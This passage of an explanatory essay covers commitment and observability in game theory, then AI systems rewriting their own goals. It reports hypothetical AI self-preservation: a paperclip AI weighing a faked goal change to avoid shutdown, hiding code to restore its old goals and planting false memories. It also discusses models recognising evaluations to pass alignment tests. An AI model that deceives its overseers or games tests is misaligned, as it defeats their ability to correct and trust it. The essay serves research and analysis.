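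Secret contracts can also matter in games with more than one Nash equilibrium. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer can make a low or a high offer. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

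Now suppose the responder can first hire an agent, at a total cost of $1. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A tough contract rewards the agent for rejecting a low offer, and a weak one rewards the agent for accepting anything. Hiring a weak agent to accept a low offer would waste money. A proposer who reasons this way will conclude that the agent is tough, and will therefore make the high offer, which leaves the responder with $4 instead of $1.

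This is consistent with Katz. The high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game, but it rested on a threat to reject $1 that the responder would not have carried out. The agent makes that threat credible. The quantity market has only one Nash equilibrium, so there is no such threat for a secret contract to make credible.

A proposer who instead thinks that hiring an agent was a mistake, and that there is at least a one in five chance that the agent is weak, should still make the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok find this reasoning implausible because people don't hire agents by accident. But in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, responders with unobserved delegates got less than those who bargained for themselves, so real proposers don't seem to infer that a hired agent is tough. The example also assumes that the responder can't change the agent's contract after seeing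 a low offer.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise describe situations in which a hidden delegate helps a principal who could have played the game in person. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

### A signal that is occasionally wrong

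Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a commitment can be worth nothing even if others see it 99% of the time.

The game between Row and Column shows why. Row wants Column to play Right, but Column will do so only if it expects Row to play Up. Row first decides whether to adopt a preference for Up, and Column then gets a signal of Row's decision. The signal is wrong 1% of the time.

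Suppose Column is certain that Row has adopted the preference. If the signal indicates that Row hasn't, Column will attribute this to the 1% error and play Right anyway. But then Row does better by keeping its original preferences and playing Down, which gives it 4 instead of 3, so Column's certainty was mistaken.

Now suppose Column is certain that Row has not changed. Column then plays Left whatever the signal, and Row does not change because changing would give it 0 instead of 1. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which neither player randomises. The same holds even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million. If the signal were perfect, Column could never dismiss evidence that Row had kept its old preferences.

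Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that there is no good reason to consider only pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players randomise, and its outcome is close to the outcome under perfect observation when the observation error is small.

In the game above, let *e* be the chance that the signal is wrong. In the mixed equilibrium, Row adopts the preference for Up with probability 1 − *e*. When the signal indicates Up, Column plays Right. When it indicates Down, Row is equally likely to have kept its preferences or to have changed them and had the signal come out wrong. Column then plays Right with probability (2 − 6*e*)/(3 − 6*e*), which makes Row indifferent between changing and not changing.

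| The signal is right | Row changes | Column plays Right after a Down signal | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 99% | 66% | 2.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | 2.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 2.67 |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 2.25 |

Row keeps most of the advantage until the signal is quite poor. If the signal is right less than two-thirds of the time, the mixed equilibrium disappears and Row's payoff falls back to 1. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found that the corresponding limit is 75% in Bagwell's own example, which has different payoffs.

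*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with many players. Except in games with special payoffs, at least one outcome that is credible under perfect observation approximately survives a little noise in observation.

Bagwell's argument depends on Column being certain what Row has done before any signal arrives. A little real doubt restores the signal's value. Suppose Row ends up with the opposite of the preferences it intended 5% of the time. If Column expects Row to try to change and then gets a Down signal, it is more likely that the attempt failed (5% × 99%, or 4.95%) than that the signal was wrong (95% × 1%, or 0.95%). Column therefore acts on the signal, and Row gets about 2.87 by trying to change and 1.13 by not trying. In this game the signal matters as long as Row's mistakes are more common than the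 signal's errors. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, credit this kind of result to Adolph (1996).

This is also why imperfect recognition could protect a vengeful victim. The attackers in that case faced a mix of vengeful and mild people, so they could learn something from each victim's appearance.

But players who learn by trial and error may not reach the mixed equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag compared several kinds of learning in Bagwell's game. When everyone in an unlimited population gradually switched to best replies, the only long-run result was the outcome close to full commitment. Under all the other processes they studied, people could end up ignoring the signal. In a finite population with rare random experiments, they nearly always did so in the long run if the population was larger than 1/*e*, which is 100 people when the error is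 1%.

### Students who trusted the signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's result on students in Berlin. A leader chose between two actions, and a follower then chose between two replies. A leader who committed earned 4.80 marks if the follower gave the best reply, but only 1.60 if the follower ignored the commitment. In the equilibrium without commitment, the leader earned 3.20.

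In the noisy versions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers replied before opening the envelope. Everyone kept the same role and met a new partner each round.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Number of leaders | Committed in the first round | Committed in the last round |
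|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| 1% | 20 | 65% | 95% |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 35% | 70% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 27% | 82% |

With 10% noise, most leaders began as Bagwell's argument would suggest, but they committed more often as they learned that followers would respond. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, and across the noisy sessions they ignored a signal of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases. Commitment didn't increase in the sessions without noise, which Huck and Müller put down mainly to boredom with such a simple game.

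Followers had good reason to rely on the signal. In the first round with 10% noise, about two-thirds of leaders had not committed, so followers could not have assumed commitment without it. Play later came close to van Damme and Hurkens' mixed equilibrium, although followers received too few signals of non-commitment to test that part of it properly. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

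A signal is easy to interpret when there are only two actions. Huck and Müller thought that leaders might keep only part of their advantage in markets where firms can choose among many quantities.

### Rivals who have to pay to look

Even a perfectly accurate signal is useless if nobody looks at it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action gives both sides the same payoffs as if the action were invisible. The result also covers indirect commitments like those Bulow and colleagues studied.

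Suppose a firm in the quantity market sets its output first, and its rival can pay a small fee to see that output. For any given chance that the rival will look, the first firm has exactly one most profitable output. The rival can work out that output without looking, so it doesn't pay the fee. But if the rival never looks, the first firm can't influence the rival by making more, and each firm makes 20 units.

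The advantage can survive in a game with few actions. Suppose seeing Row's preferences lowers Column's payoff by 0.1. There is an equilibrium in which Row changes its preferences 95% of the time, and Column looks one time in three and otherwise plays Right without looking. Row gets 3 on average whether it changes or not. Because Row keeps its original preferences 5% of the time, looking gains Column just enough to offset the 0.1.

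Giving the second mover more choice about how closely to look may also help preserve the value of commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal. These contests have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value when players are not perfectly rational, which fits the behaviour of the students in Berlin.

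### Why hidden preferences drift back

When preferences spread by selection, nobody has to believe a signal for strategic reasons, but it matters just as much whether others can see the preferences. Each firm earns 288 in the population of firms that act as if their units cost 28 instead of 40. A newcomer that sees its costs correctly earns only 256 if its rivals can tell that it does.

If rivals can't tell firms apart, they make 24 units against a newcomer with a correct view of its costs, as they do against one another. The newcomer's best reply is 18 units, which earns it 324, more than the 288 its rivals earn against one another. Firms with correct views of their costs therefore spread, and the population moves back to 20 units and a profit of 400 each. If rivals sometimes recognise a newcomer, and the newcomer can tell when they have, it still earns more than 288 on average as long as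 they recognise it less than about 53% of the time.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) as showing that people whose preferences are private, and who meet at random, evolve to care only about their own material payoff. According to Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, any lasting outcome in Ely and Yilankaya's (2001) model must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

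Hidden preferences have no effect on how others behave. Everyone faces the same mixture of partners' actions, so nobody can earn more than a person who chooses the materially best reply to that mixture. But selection doesn't remove odd preferences that never affect behaviour. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), newcomers who act like the existing population earn the same as it does, and the two can coexist.

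### A small chance of being recognised

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied what happens when people see a partner's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. If people always see their partner's preferences, only efficient outcomes can last, because of the secret handshake. If they never do, only Nash equilibria in material payoffs can last, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing action alone, can last.

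For outcomes in pure strategies, these conclusions mostly hold when preferences are almost perfectly observable or almost unobservable. The exception is that some inefficient strict equilibria last when nobody can observe others' preferences but fail if there is any chance of observing them.

The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose everyone defects. Newcomers arrive who are indifferent between the two actions, and who cooperate when they recognise one of their own and defect otherwise. Each recognises the other with probability *p*, independently. When two newcomers meet, each earns on average

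2*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p* − *p*².

The newcomers' average payoff with each other is greater than 1 for any *p* above zero. If *p* is 0.01, they average about 1.02 with each other and 1 with everyone else, so they spread. Even rare recognition leaves them ahead, because the partner gains more from help than the helper loses, and each newcomer gives and receives help equally often.

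The handshake works less well when both sides must change together. Suppose two people get 2 each if both choose a new standard, 1 each if both keep the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. Newcomers who adopt the new standard only when they recognise each other will often fail to match. If each independently recognises the other with probability *p*, they average 1 − 2*p* + 3*p*², which is greater than 1 only if *p* is above two-thirds. So a small chance of recognition upsets some inefficient equilibria but not others.

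### When hidden generosity survives

The results for hidden preferences assume that people know how others will behave on average. Gamba drops this assumption and finds that altruism can spread even though nobody can see it. In her example, two people take turns deciding whether to stop or continue a game.

| What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
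| Second player stops next | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops at the last turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists want the highest total, so they always continue. Selfish people believe that others are unlikely to continue, so they stop at their first opportunity and never discover whether they were wrong. If a share *q* of the population is altruistic and people play each role half the time, altruists earn 3*q* on average and selfish people earn 0.5 + *q*. Altruists therefore do better when they make up more than a quarter of the population.

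The result is fragile, because a selfish person who experimented could learn to exploit the altruists. A selfish first player could continue and, if the partner also continued, take 3 at the last turn. When more than a third of people are altruists, this earns more on average than stopping immediately.

Alger and Weibull found a more robust exception. In their model, preferences are hidden and people know how others behave on average, but people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Relatives tend to share preferences, for example, and so do people who grew up in the same place or hold the same religion.

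Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*. A rare newcomer who does *x* meets a fellow newcomer with probability *s* and a member of the existing population, who does *y*, the rest of the time. The newcomer's average payoff is

(1 − *s*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *s* × π(*x*, *x*).

People who want to maximise exactly this expression put some weight on their own payoff and some on what they would get if everyone acted as they do, which is a version of Kant's test for moral rules. Alger and Weibull call such people *homo moralis*. If the weight on the moral part equals *s*, the existing population already does what would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best match its payoff.

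In the quantity market with *s* at 0.5, selfish firms make 20 units and earn 400. A newcomer that makes 16.7 units earns about 417, because half its meetings are with another firm that makes the same amount. Selection leads to firms that put equal weight on the two parts, make about 17.1 units each and earn about 441.

In this model, firms don't respond to their rivals' preferences, so generosity doesn't work as a commitment. Generous firms gain because they are generous to one another. A single firm that adopted generous preferences would gain nothing unless the firms it met were likely to have them too.

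In *Homo Moralis*, people have no control over whom they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete without an account of how preferences affect matching. But people who choose their partners need some way to tell who is generous.

### Why useful signs attract mimics

Models usually take as given how well people can read one another's preferences. According to Gamba, Samuelson objected in 2001 that a satisfactory theory should explain this observability instead of assuming it. Robson and Samuelson (2011) proposed studying how both the signs of preferences and people's reactions to them evolve.

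A sign becomes worth faking as soon as others respond to it. Suppose many Rows wear a red badge that marks a real preference for Up, and Columns play Right when they see it. A genuine badge-wearer gets 3, while a Row that wears the badge but still prefers Down gets 4. If one badge-wearer in ten is a fake at first, and each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, fakes become the majority of badge-wearers after eight generations. Columns then do better by ignoring the badge, and when they do, genuine badge-wearers get 0 and fakes still get 1.

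The secret handshake has the same weakness. Two firms that recognise each other and make 15 units each earn 450. If one of them gives the right sign but makes 22.5 units, it earns about 506 and its partner earns about 338.

A sign can remain useful if faking it carries a large enough penalty or often fails. In the badge example, a fake gets 1 more than a genuine badge-wearer, so the badge keeps fakes out if the penalty for wearing it is more than 1 larger for them than for genuine wearers. If there is no penalty but Columns detect a fake with probability *c* and then play Left, a fake averages 4 − 3*c*, which is less than 3 if Columns catch more than a third of fakes.

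Friedman and Singh left open what would stop mild people from faking vengefulness. Part of the answer may be that vengeful people rarely have to retaliate if their vengefulness deters attacks, so a fake gains little by avoiding it. The badge-wearers gave up 1 at every meeting by playing Up, but a vengeful person gives something up only when someone attacks. If retaliating lowers the avenger's payoff by 1 and an attack happens once in a hundred meetings, a fake gains only 0.01 per meeting on average. Even a slight difficulty in keeping up the act would outweigh that. Frank's outward signs of emotion could therefore stay fairly reliable without being very hard to fake, as long as they deter nearly everyone.

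Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of deception and preferences* lets the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. People differ in sophistication, which carries a fitness penalty. In some meetings, a more sophisticated person can mislead a less sophisticated one about their preferences and intentions. In the rest, people see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin find that, essentially, only efficient outcomes can last, and that under some further assumptions an efficient outcome lasts only if deceiving people lowers the deceiver's fitness more than it raises it.

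When the two firms make 15 units each, one that deceives its partner and makes 22.5 instead gains about 56. If the sophistication this requires costs 20 per meeting and the deception works a quarter of the time, the average gain is 14, which is less than the cost, so honest firms do better. If it works half the time, the average gain is 28 and deceivers spread. Cheap deception can therefore keep a population from settling on any outcome, because deceivers exploit an efficient outcome, and newcomers who recognise each other displace an inefficient one.

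## An AI that rewrites its own goals

People can rarely change their own preferences at will. The man facing the robber needed a drug to change his, and an owner who wants a more aggressive firm hires a manager with different aims. An AI system that could edit its own program might be able to replace one goal with another directly and show others that it had done so.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro raised this possibility as an exception to a general rule. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all systems able to improve themselves would protect their utility functions. A utility function scores each possible outcome, and an agent with one does whatever it expects to score highest. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a malicious arsonist changing a book-loving system so that its goal is to burn books. The changed system would work against its original goals.

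Omohundro credits the exception to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, a system could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and reveal this to its opponent, who might then decide not to attack. The opponent has to believe that the change is real, and as with vengeful people, the system benefits only if attackers recognise the change often enough.

Bostrom calls his version of the exception "social signaling" and gives a more peaceful example. An agent can miss out on good deals because partners don't trust it to do its part. It could make honouring its past commitments a final goal and let partners verify this. An agent that really has this goal has the usual reason to keep it, even if it could change its goals again, because losing the goal would make it more likely to break its commitments.

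### When an AI would gain by changing

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström developed the idea at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) They argue that an AI should rewrite its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old ones better. The change will normally do so only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its goals.

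An AI can sometimes serve its current goals by rewriting them. This can look contradictory, because the AI could adopt any behaviour that serves those goals better without changing them. But Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who has a scanner that reads utility functions and who will destroy everything the AI values unless it changes its utility function. Changing only its behaviour would not satisfy the villain, because the scanner would still detect the old goals.

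How much an AI changes its goals therefore depends on the other agents it faces. An AI that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else can ignore what others think of it, so it keeps its goals. One that faces a few agents strong enough to matter will probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues think an AI in fierce competition with equals might give up almost everything it originally wanted.

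They illustrate the middle case with a story about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers discover that it has made itself more intelligent and consider turning it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it makes its code easier for them to read. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

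By its original goal, the AI would do better to fake the change if it could avoid being caught. In the story it considers this but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it. Suppose it will make 100 paperclips if it fakes successfully, 50 if it really changes and none if the programmers turn it off. If they catch a fake with probability *c*, faking yields 100 × (1 − *c*) paperclips on average, so a real change is better only if *c* is above one half. If they insisted on a bigger change that left only 20 paperclips, they would have to catch more than 80% of fakes. They would also have to catch more fakes if they sometimes turned off honest AIs by mistake. If they did this to one honest AI in five, the 50 paperclips from a real change would fall to 40 on average, and they would need to catch more than 60% of fakes instead of half.

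An AI probably gets harder to catch faking a change in its goals as it becomes more intelligent. If so, its incentive to change them sincerely is strongest while it is still fairly weak.

The paper's title refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which each combination of intelligence and goals is possible in some environment, from a strong one, in which each is possible in every environment. They reject only the strong version, because an AI's intelligence would affect which goals it chose to adopt. Bostrom's wording doesn't commit him to the strong version, and his list of exceptions includes the kind of change Miller and colleagues describe. They don't think their argument weakens the case for worrying about AI.

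### Reputation, and a castle that honesty loses

People often keep promises because they want others to trust them next time. Miller and colleagues suggest that this motive is weaker for an AI that can rewrite its own goals. After publicly breaking a promise, it could win back trust by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, so it has less to lose, and others should rely less on its concern for its reputation. But this assumes that people would believe the change. If they can't check the AI's goals, a broken promise still does lasting damage to its reputation, much as it would for a person.

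Once others know an AI could make itself honest, they may also distrust it if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that visibly forces a person to tell the truth. If such spells existed, someone who went on a first date without casting one would look suspicious.

However, an AI can lose by making itself unable to lie. In one example, an AI will have to defend a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, and one who knows it is weak will destroy it. An attacker who isn't sure will raid the surrounding fields, which does less damage.

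Suppose the AI loses 10 if its fields are raided and 100 if its castle is destroyed. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, so the AI loses 10. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, and destroys it. The honest AI loses nothing half the time and 100 the other half, or 50 on average. Honesty would be better only if the loss from a raid were more than half the loss from the castle's destruction.

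The AI could avoid this loss by also making itself dislike discussing its defences. If the attacker knew about this dislike, the attacker could no longer infer anything from the AI's silence. The attacker would raid the fields, and the AI would lose 10 while remaining honest. But the dislike would have to be strong enough to keep the AI silent even when the castle was strong and saying so would save the fields.

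Resisting blackmail also requires a carefully chosen preference. An AI could publicly give itself a strong aversion to giving in, so that blackmailers would have no reason to threaten it. But Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who won't accept less than $80 when splitting $100 seems close to a blackmailer, while a café that won't hand over a coffee without payment doesn't. Too broad an aversion could also stop the AI from paying an enemy to become an ally.

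In "Pascal's mugging", someone threatens enormous harm that they almost certainly can't inflict. If a stranger threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips and the AI thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real, the expected loss is 1,000 paperclips. An AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips would hand over up to that many to prevent it. It could protect itself by ceasing to care about very unlikely harms that people threaten. The change has to be limited to threats, because an AI that ignored all unlikely harms would also neglect real dangers, such as a rare fire in its factory.

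### Loopholes and hidden ways back

An agent that adopts a new preference may still find a way around it. Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, and expects a capable system to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the work. An AI with a distaste for breaking promises might build a second program to break them. To close this loophole, the AI would have to want the promised results themselves, so that it would object to any program preventing them.

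Miller and colleagues describe a more devious trick. The AI really changes its goals, but first hides code that will later restore the old ones. Anyone who examines its goals in the meantime will find the new ones. It may even have given itself false memories to conceal what it did. Once it has the new goals, it doesn't want to change back, so it has to spend resources looking for traps it may have set for itself. The need for this search and the suspicion of others who know about the trick both make changing its goals less attractive in the first place.

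Other agents don't need to be certain that the change will last. In the game between Row and Column, Column does better by playing Right if it thinks Row is more likely than not to still prefer Up. The programmers in the story have much more at stake. If they gain 1 by trusting the AI when the change lasts and lose 999 when it doesn't, they should trust it only if the chance of a switch back is below one in a thousand.

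### A series of changes that ends badly

Even if every change of goals is sincere and looks like a gain at the time, the result can be terrible by the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form a binding alliance by each changing its goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. Then a powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

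The numbers below are made up for illustration. The original score counts only paperclips, and the shared score is the average of paperclips and thumbtacks.

| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Original score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance and no third AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance and no third AI | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| War with the third AI | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Surrender to the third AI | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

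With the shared goals, surrender scores 100 and war scores 40, so the former paperclip maximiser agrees to hate paperclips. With its original goal, it would have chosen war and kept 40 paperclips.

The alliance could still have been a good bet. Let *q* be the chance of meeting the third AI, and suppose war would leave 40 paperclips with or without an alliance. The paperclip maximiser expects 120 × (1 − *q*) paperclips if it joins the alliance and 100 × (1 − *q*) + 40*q* if it doesn't. Joining is better if *q* is below one third.

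Miller and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, the AI can adopt a strong aversion along with the shared goals. The aversion would be to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. The AI would then refuse to surrender, and joining the alliance would be better for every value of *q* below 1. The third AI might not make its threat if it could see that the threat wouldn't work.

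The thumbtack maximiser still has to accept the safeguard, but it shouldn't object much to a rule that only blocks further changes. However, Miller and colleagues note that partners will trust an AI less if it made its new goals easier to undo while it was still acting on its old ones.

### Would competition erase the original goals?

The paper's boldest argument is about many AIs that compete for the resources they need to survive. They all have the same technology, any AI that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Each day, every AI meets another in a game where the two can reliably cooperate only if each sees suitable goals in the other. An AI gives a share *p* of its utility function's weight to goals that make others treat it well, and the rest to its original goals. If a higher *p* always brings in more resources, the AIs with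 a lower *p* die, and *p* approaches 1 among the survivors.

One of the three authors teaches the logic to students with an example. A wizard offers to free 70% of a starving city from the need to eat, and will choose the people who have mutilated themselves the most. If the winners had mutilated themselves only slightly, some of the losers would have outdone them to avoid starving. So people either accept death or mutilate themselves almost to death.

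A higher *p* probably wouldn't always bring in more resources. A partner mainly wants to know whether an AI will keep an agreement. If breaking it would gain the AI 10 units by its original goals, a dislike of betrayal equal to 11 units is enough to stop it, and raising that dislike to 1,000 changes nothing. Miller and colleagues write that one would prefer an ally who gives 51% of their weight to loyalty over one who gives 50%. That is true only if some temptation would sway the 50% ally but not the 51% ally, and if partners can measure goals that precisely. Very large temptations may occasionally arise, so extra loyalty could still have some value, but that value probably shrinks as *p* rises.

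Heifetz and colleagues' model of competing firms also gives some reason for doubt. In it, selection favoured firms that acted as if each unit cost 28 instead of 40, and eliminated firms with more extreme distortions.

An AI could also keep its original goal by being patient. If it wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, it has strong reason to concentrate on survival now. It may then act exactly like an AI that wants only to survive, in which case competition would not favor one over the other. The argument therefore works only if rivals can see what an AI ultimately wants, as well as what it does, and distrust it for its long-term plans.

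Miller and colleagues note that the AIs might agree to limit *p*. Visible goals would make cheating easier to detect, although an AI might reveal its altered goals to only one neighbour. They also note that there need not be a single best set of goals, since aggressive and passive AIs could coexist, much as stubborn and flexible bargainers can. An AI that accepts only changes that increase the expected number of paperclips would probably never stop caring about them entirely. In the story, the AI ends up giving paperclips only a small weight, but it has so many resources that it still devotes an enormous amount to them.

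### Could the AI keep its goals and follow a policy?

An AI that can rewrite its goals might also be able to stick to a policy, which would make new goals unnecessary. Bostrom makes a related point in a footnote about evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. An agent that follows this theory may believe that similar agents elsewhere will probably choose as it does. It might then adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because this would be evidence that they will do the same. Bostrom notes that the agent could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had that goal. His example doesn't depend on anyone observing the agent, but an observed agent could use the same approach.

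Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory goes further. An agent that follows it asks what its decision procedure should recommend, given that other agents may be predicting that procedure. If Column can predict Row perfectly, a Row that follows this theory plays Up even after Column has moved, and gets 3 without changing its preferences, just as a resolute Row would. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that decision theory probably matters for cases like blackmail, but leave it aside.

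An AI may not need new goals if it can commit to a policy instead, but other players still have to be able to observe that policy. Suppose Column predicts Row correctly with probability *a*. Row gets 3*a* on average from a policy of playing Up and 4 − 3*a* from a policy of playing Down, so Up is better only if *a* is above two thirds. If Row rewrites its preferences instead, and Column reads them correctly with probability *a*, Row again gets 3*a* with the change and 4 − 3*a* without it. Column therefore has to be equally accurate in both cases.

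The policy may also be harder for Column to read. A Row that really likes Up plays it whatever Column knows, but a Row that follows functional decision theory plays Up only if it thinks Column can predict it well enough. This protects Row, which gets 1 instead of 0 when Column knows nothing about it. But Column has to work out how Row makes decisions and what Row believes about Column. AI agents that could read each other's programs might be able to do this.

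### What outsiders can check in 2026

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write out their goals clearly, so that later versions would pursue the same goals. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings, called weights, that developers adjust through training. Nobody can look up a utility function in such a system.

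Developers publish descriptions of the goals and conduct they want from their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification. These documents resemble the pay plans that companies announced before 2006, which rivals had little reason to believe. Even a sincere developer may fail to train a model to match the description.

Outsiders can also test a model by running it through thousands of situations, which nobody could do to find out whether a person is vengeful. Suppose a model that is only pretending to have a certain goal has a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and gives itself away whenever it fails to recognise one. Its chance of passing 50 tests is about one in 200. But if all the tests share a feature that reveals them, such as fake bank accounts, it can pass every one, and running more of them provides no further evidence of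 its goal.

This problem already affects how people interpret test results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have known they were being evaluated. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

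Access to the weights would let outsiders run their own tests in private and use interpretability methods to study what happens inside the network. That might expose some kinds of deception, but nobody can yet derive a complete list of a model's goals from its weights. Anyone with the weights can also copy the model, so a company has a strong reason not to share them with the rivals it might want to convince.

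A model's developer has the best access to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment (goals or conduct at odds with what the developer intended) that runs through all their behaviour. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned ones, and an analysis of the training and tests of the models themselves. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find than it expects. A hidden switch back to old goals would be an extreme example of such confined misalignment.

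METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival or trading partner who read only the public version would have been too confident.

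Some AIs may still be able to make credible commitments despite these difficulties. Anthropic was assessing the risk of catastrophic harm, where even a small chance of error matters, but Column only needs to know whether Row will play Up, and a signal that is right 80% of the time lets Row keep most of its advantage. Someone selling goods to an AI agent could learn from past sales whether it pays its bills, without knowing its other goals. But such evidence can't support the exchange in the paperclip story, where people let an AI become more powerful than themselves because they believe it has changed.

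An outsider may also become convinced but be unable to explain why. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research rather than goals, Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Its reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment. Miller and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement between AIs, in which a trusted program examines each AI's code and reveals only its utility function. That would be enough for a commitment as long as the other side trusted the examiner.

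### Proving which model is acting

A partner who has checked an AI's goals still has to know that it is dealing with the same AI later. Software is easy to replace, so a company could show a partner one model and then use another, or retrain the first one after the inspection. The company is then like an owner who can secretly rewrite a manager's contract. A partner who expects the model to be switched or retrained will ignore what the inspection showed.

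Cryptography can help with part of this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Retraining the model would change its weights, so the company could no longer produce valid proofs for the original commitment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That might be acceptable for a few important decisions, but probably not for every message an agent sends.

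Such a proof identifies the model without revealing its goals. If the model contained a hidden trigger when the provider committed to it, every proof would still be valid after the trigger went off. The method is most useful when combined with testing, because it lets a partner confirm that the model it tested is the one making the decision.

An AI could also change one copy of itself and keep another with its original goals. The man who drank the drug had no unaffected copy of himself who could open the safe. If the unchanged copy can cancel the changed one's agreements or take back its money, the partner gains little from even a thorough inspection of the changed copy. The partner also has to check which copy controls the money.

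## People who give their learning agents false goals

An AI that rewrites its goals gains only if others can tell that it has changed. Someone who uses a learning agent may not have to convince anyone, because they can keep their own goals, give the agent false ones, and let the other side's agent learn the first agent's behavior by trial and error.

Online advertisers already use software in roughly this way. An advertiser enters a few facts into a website, such as what a click is worth, and a program then bids on the advertiser's behalf in one auction after another. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can often do better by lying to their own programs, even though the programs optimize for whatever goal they are given.

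### The agents' game and the users' game

In their model, each user has a learning agent, and the agents play the same game many times. After every round, each agent sees what the others did and can adjust. The agents use methods that keep their regret low. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is

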